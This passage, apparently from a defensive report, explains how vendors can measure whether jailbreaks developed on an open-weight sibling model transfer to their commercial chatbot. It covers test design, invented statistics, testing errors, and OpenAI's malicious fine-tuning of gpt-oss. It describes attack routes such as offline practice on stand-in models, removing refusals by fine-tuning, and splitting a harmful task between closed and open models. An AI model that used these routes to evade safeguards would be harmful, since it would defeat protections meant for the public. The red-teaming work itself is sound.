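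Much of the research concerns transfer, but many attackers target the service directly, without using a stand-in model. In an example from the US standards agency NIST (2025), researchers found 100 deliberate deceptions among 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing websites was unsure about. The deceptions relied on simple tricks such as cropping or blurring an image. If simple direct attempts get past a chatbot's safeguards as often as transferred attacks do, the open model hardly changes the success rate. It could still make attackers harder to notice, because they can practise offline. Testers should therefore also record how many queries each method sent to the service and how many accounts the vendor blocked.

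The unrelated model should match the sibling in ability and in how hard it is to attack. Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 would have been reasonable candidates for comparison with gpt-oss-120b, since OpenAI found them competitive with it in biology. Testers have to measure resistance to jailbreaks separately, because models with similar biology scores may not be equally hard to jailbreak. If the unrelated model is much easier to break, testers may settle for weaker attacks on it, which would make the sibling look more useful to attackers than it is.

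*New Wide-Net-Casting Jailbreak Attacks Risk Large Models* (2026) comes fairly close to comparing related and unrelated source models. It tested attacks on closed models that read both images and text, and paired each with an open model that seemed likely to resemble it. Two of the pairs share a developer: Qwen2-VL-7B with the closed Qwen-VL-Max, and GLM-4V-9B with GLM-4V-Plus. For GPT-4o, it used MiniGPT-4, an unrelated model with similar behaviour. The attacks worked better with these pairings than with random ones. This is some evidence that an open model from the same developer helps an attacker, but because the GPT-4o pair doesn't share a developer, the comparison can't show how much a shared developer contributed.

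### The procedure

1. Write down what the two models share and what decision the test should inform. A vendor deciding whether to publish needs a different level of certainty from an outsider writing a report.
2. Choose the targets. The vendor should test the commercial model with its filters off and then the full service, because the difference shows how much the filters contribute. An outsider can usually test only the full service and needs the vendor's permission to do so.
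3. Choose several hundred requests that the service should refuse, spread over different kinds of harm. Add some harmless ones, since a service that refuses everything would otherwise get a perfect score.
4. Give each of the three methods the same preparation time and the same number of scored attempts per request. Five attempts are a reasonable minimum.
5. Choose a judge and define success before seeing any answers. The judge should come from a third developer, and people should read every answer it counts as a success, along with a sample of the rest.
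6. Try the prepared attacks on their own source models first and record how many work there.
7. Run the three sets on the service in random order, from similar accounts and on the same days. Log every block, error and change of model.
8. Compare the results request by request as well as in total.

The testers also need to be about as skilled as the attackers they represent. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations that match the capabilities of likely misusers, and gives fine-tuning and extra computing time as examples. Some testers in a transfer test should therefore be able to retrain the open model as well as write prompts for it. If the vendor plans to publish several sizes, the testers should start with the largest, because Rodríguez Béjar and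 colleagues found that larger open models tended to yield attacks that transfer more widely.

### An invented example

Suppose a vendor tests 300 requests with each method and replays each attack five times. A request counts as a success if at least one of the five answers is harmful. All the numbers here are invented.

| Attacks prepared on | Successes | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The open sibling | 12 of 300 | 4% | 2.3–6.9% |
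| An unrelated open model | 3 of 300 | 1% | 0.3–2.9% |
| The service itself | 6 of 300 | 2% | 0.9–4.3% |

The interval is a range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. Anyone who calculates such intervals for many tests will capture the true rate about 95% of the time. These come from Wilson's formula, which works better than simpler ones when successes are rare:

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

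Here $\hat p$ is the measured rate, $n$ is the number of requests, and $z$ is 1.96. For the sibling, this gives (0.0464 ± 0.0231) / 1.0128, or 2.3% to 6.9%.

The sibling's attacks probably work better than the unrelated model's. If the two sources were equally useful, 15 successes would split 12 to 3 or more unevenly only about 3.5% of the time. The intervals for the two success rates overlap slightly, between 2.3% and 2.9%, but that alone doesn't mean the rates are the same. The size of the difference is much less certain. The measured gap is 3 points, with a 95% interval from about 0.5 to 5.9 points. At the low end, the sibling's attacks would succeed on one more request in 200 than the unrelated model's, and at the high end, one more in 17.

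The comparison with direct attacks is even less clear. The sibling leads by 2 points, with an interval from about −0.9 to 5.1, so it may add nothing to what attackers can achieve by testing the service itself. Four times as many requests would settle this if the success rates stayed the same. Out of 1,200 requests each, the sibling would have 48 successes, the unrelated model 12 and direct attacks 24. The interval for the sibling's lead would then be 1.8 to 4.3 points over the unrelated model and 0.6 to 3.4 points over direct attacks.

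The vendor can learn more from the original 300 requests by checking which ones each model's attacks succeeded on. Suppose the sibling's attacks succeeded on two of the three requests where the unrelated model's attacks did. Then the sibling's attacks alone succeeded on ten requests, and the unrelated model's alone on one. If the two models were equally useful sources of attacks, a split at least this uneven would occur about 1.2% of the time, so this is stronger evidence than the totals alone.

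Even a clear difference wouldn't prove a family effect. To calculate that effect, the vendor also needs another company's permission to replay both sets on that company's closed model.

A vendor whose test produces no successful attacks can't conclude that the success rate is zero. If the true rate were 1%, a test of 300 requests would still produce no successes about 5% of the time ($0.99^{300} \approx 0.049$). As a rule of thumb, the highest plausible rate after a test with no successes is 3 divided by the number of requests, which is 1% for 300. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 requests without a success. For a service that receives 10,000 such attacks a month, the difference between 1% and 0.1% is 90 harmful answers a month.

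### Errors and how they show

| Error | How it shows |
|---|---|
| The attacks are weak, and the service looks safe | They also fail on the open model used to prepare them |
| The judge is too lenient | People who read the "successes" find vague or useless answers |
| The filters are off | The full service and the bare model have the same success rate, and the log contains no blocks |
| Testers try each attack only once | A second run gives a similar total from different requests |
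| The vendor has already patched well-known attacks | Published attacks fail, while new ones of the same type succeed |
| The service has flagged the test accounts | Success falls during the test, whichever source the attacks came from |

Weak attacks are probably the most dangerous of these errors, because they produce the result a vendor hopes for. Suppose attacks on only 30 of the 300 requests work on the sibling, and none of them works on the service. The TSR is zero, but this is weak evidence about attacks that do work on the sibling. By the rule of thumb, up to 10% of those could still transfer.

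Small errors by the judge matter a lot when successes are rare. In the example, each method produces 1,500 answers. If the judge wrongly counts 1% of harmless answers as harmful, it will report about 15 false successes per method, more than the sibling's total. Even an error rate of 0.2% could account for all three of the unrelated model's successes. People should therefore read every reported success, which takes little time when there are only 21.

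If an attack works on one try in ten, a single replay will detect it 10% of the time and five replays about 41% of the time. Attackers with a downloaded model can make many more attempts. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, estimated that the model would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of a set of professional-level hacking challenges. The researchers thought well-resourced attackers might manage that in private but would probably be deterred on live systems, where somebody could notice. An assessor can account for this difference by giving testers hundreds of tries on the open model and only a handful on the commercial service.

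Testing only with published attacks is an old mistake in this field. NIST notes that researchers have a history of publishing defences they tested against weak attackers, only for stronger attacks to break them. One group circumvented 13 published defences by designing attacks around each one. The vendor's testers should know how the service's filters work so that they can design attacks in the same way.

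### What OpenAI tested before it released gpt-oss

OpenAI studied how dangerous an attacker could make its open model, gpt-oss-120b. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* assumes the attacker has technical expertise and perhaps several million dollars to spend on computing, but can't build such a model from scratch. In what OpenAI's researchers call malicious fine-tuning, they rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to 0% with little loss of ability. They then trained one version further on biology and another on hacking.

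They compared the results with three open models and with OpenAI's closed o3, using a version of o3 without refusals for the biology tests. The biology version of gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and scored lower on the others. In five simulated computer networks, where a model had to carry out a whole hacking operation, none of the models succeeded without hints. SecureBio, a non-profit that ran further biology tests, found that the fine-tuned model scored about the same as o3 and about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528.

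Only gpt-oss received the hostile training, so the study underestimates what the other open models could do. This somewhat strengthens its main conclusion that the release added little to the dangers of existing open models. The researchers were less sure how well their methods drew out the model's full abilities. For instance, their training data included no real-world examples of previously unknown software flaws, and they used fairly simple tools.

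This study used closed models for comparison and to help produce training material, but it did not report testing attacks developed on gpt-oss against o3 or any other closed model. OpenAI's model card doesn't report such a test either. Its jailbreak scores for gpt-oss and o4-mini don't measure whether attacks transfer between models.

The outside reviewers came closer to the question with a recommendation that they considered urgent but OpenAI declined. They apparently wanted OpenAI to estimate how much an open model could help with requests that a closed model refuses. An attacker might get help with most of a project from a strong closed model, one innocent-looking question at a time, and use the open model for the few steps that the closed one refuses. OpenAI replied that its closed models hardly ever refused the harmless stand-in tasks used in most of its tests, so the calculation would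 reveal little. That is fair for those tasks, but OpenAI could have chosen others. A vendor can add this measurement to the three comparisons by counting the tasks that testers complete with both models together but with neither alone.

One company's release is weak evidence of what other developers do. But Casper's group knew of no other leading open model whose developer had reported even the fine-tuning test, so published tests of how an open release affects a closed model are presumably rarer still.

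### What NIST, MITRE and the EU code say about stand-in models

NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI, AI 100-2, covers attacks that are developed on a substitute model and then transferred to the target. It cites research that found that success depends mainly on how vulnerable the target is and how complex the substitute is. It also describes how researchers evaded the security company Proofpoint's email protection by training a substitute and using what they learned from it against the real system. These passages mostly concern systems that classify images, emails or malware, so they don't give rates that an assessor could apply to a chatbot. Their most useful advice for a transfer test is to use attacks adapted to the defence.

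MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI. Its entry *Use Pre-Trained Model* covers attackers who use an existing model as a stand-in for their target, and an open sibling can serve as one. Another entry, *Black-Box Transfer*, says that if the stand-in is close enough to the target, an attack that works on one will likely work on the other. Published transfer rates range from 0% to 90%, so this claim is too confident unless "close enough" simply means that attacks transfer. Neither entry requires a test. According to PromptRiskDB, an unofficial copy of ATLAS data, one listed countermeasure is to limit the release of model files that would help an attacker build an accurate stand-in. A vendor that has decided to publish its weights can follow this advice only for other components, such as its filters.

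The EU code is more demanding, though its safety chapter concerns only the few providers of the most advanced models, as the European Commission explains. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has several provisions that a transfer test would help to meet:

- Signatories must set out and justify their criteria for acceptable risk, and carry out a full risk assessment before they put a model on the market.
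- When they identify risks, they must take into account relevant information about "similar models", including serious incidents and near misses.
- They must review their safety framework at least every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to think it is no longer adequate. One example the code gives is that safeguards have become, or are likely to become, "materially less effective".

An open sibling that clearly makes attacks on a commercial model more successful seems to fit the last example. A regulator could reasonably ask the vendor how it had checked for this. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives August 2, 2026 as the date from which the Commission can request information, demand access to models or recall them.

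The code also lets a company that has shown one model to be safe rely on that result for sibling models with similar safeguards, according to a speaker in FAR.AI's talk *The EU Code of Practice*. His example is Anthropic's Claude Opus and the smaller Claude Sonnet, both closed. An open sibling loses the service's filters and monitoring once someone downloads it, so its vendor could hardly claim that the safeguards are similar. A vendor that argues two models are similar enough to share safety evidence should also expect attacks to transfer between them.

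### Deciding on the release and testing again afterwards

The vendor should agree on what result would delay the release before it runs the test, while nobody knows whom the answer will inconvenience. For the invented example, it might adopt this rule:

- If the whole interval for the sibling's lead over the better of the other two methods lies above half a point, delay the release.
- If the whole interval lies below half a point, go ahead.
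- Otherwise, test more requests, up to a maximum set in advance. If the result is still unclear then, delay.

With 300 requests, the sibling's lead over direct attacks is between −0.9 and 5.1 points, so the vendor would continue testing. With 1,200, the lead is between 0.6 and 3.4 points, so the vendor would delay. The vendor needs to set the maximum number of requests because a team that can keep adding them until it likes the result will often get that result by luck. For requests where a single answer could contribute to mass casualties, allowing half a point is far too generous, and one confirmed success that neither of the other methods achieved may be enough reason to delay.

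During the delay, the vendor can either train the service's filters on the attacks that worked or change the open model's safety training, and then test again with new attacks. It can also begin with staged access, which lets a developer watch for unexpected uses and change its plans, as Casper and colleagues point out.

A vendor that publishes open models regularly should compare each result with the service's exposure before the first release. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* warns that a series of open models can raise dangerous capabilities to a high level even if no single release adds much. Exposure to attacks could build up the same way. If six open models each add 0.4 points, each passes the half-point rule, but together they add 2.4 points.

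The commercial service keeps changing after release, while the open weights stay the same. The vendor should repeat the test whenever it updates the commercial model, its filters or its system prompt, and whenever somebody publishes a new kind of attack on the open model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends defining such triggers, because a comparison at release can't establish how much harm a model will cause later. Replaying the saved attacks from both open models takes only 3,000 queries in the example and shows whether an update has reopened an old weakness. The vendor also needs some new attacks each time, because its filters may now recognise the saved ones.

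The open model's team and the commercial service's team should also share their findings. When an outside researcher reports a jailbreak on the open model, the service's team should try it on the commercial model the same day. When the service's team finds a new attack, the open model's team should try it on the next open model, which it can still fix before release. If the two teams record every attack in one place, with its source and its result on both models, the vendor will build up the transfer data that outsiders lack.
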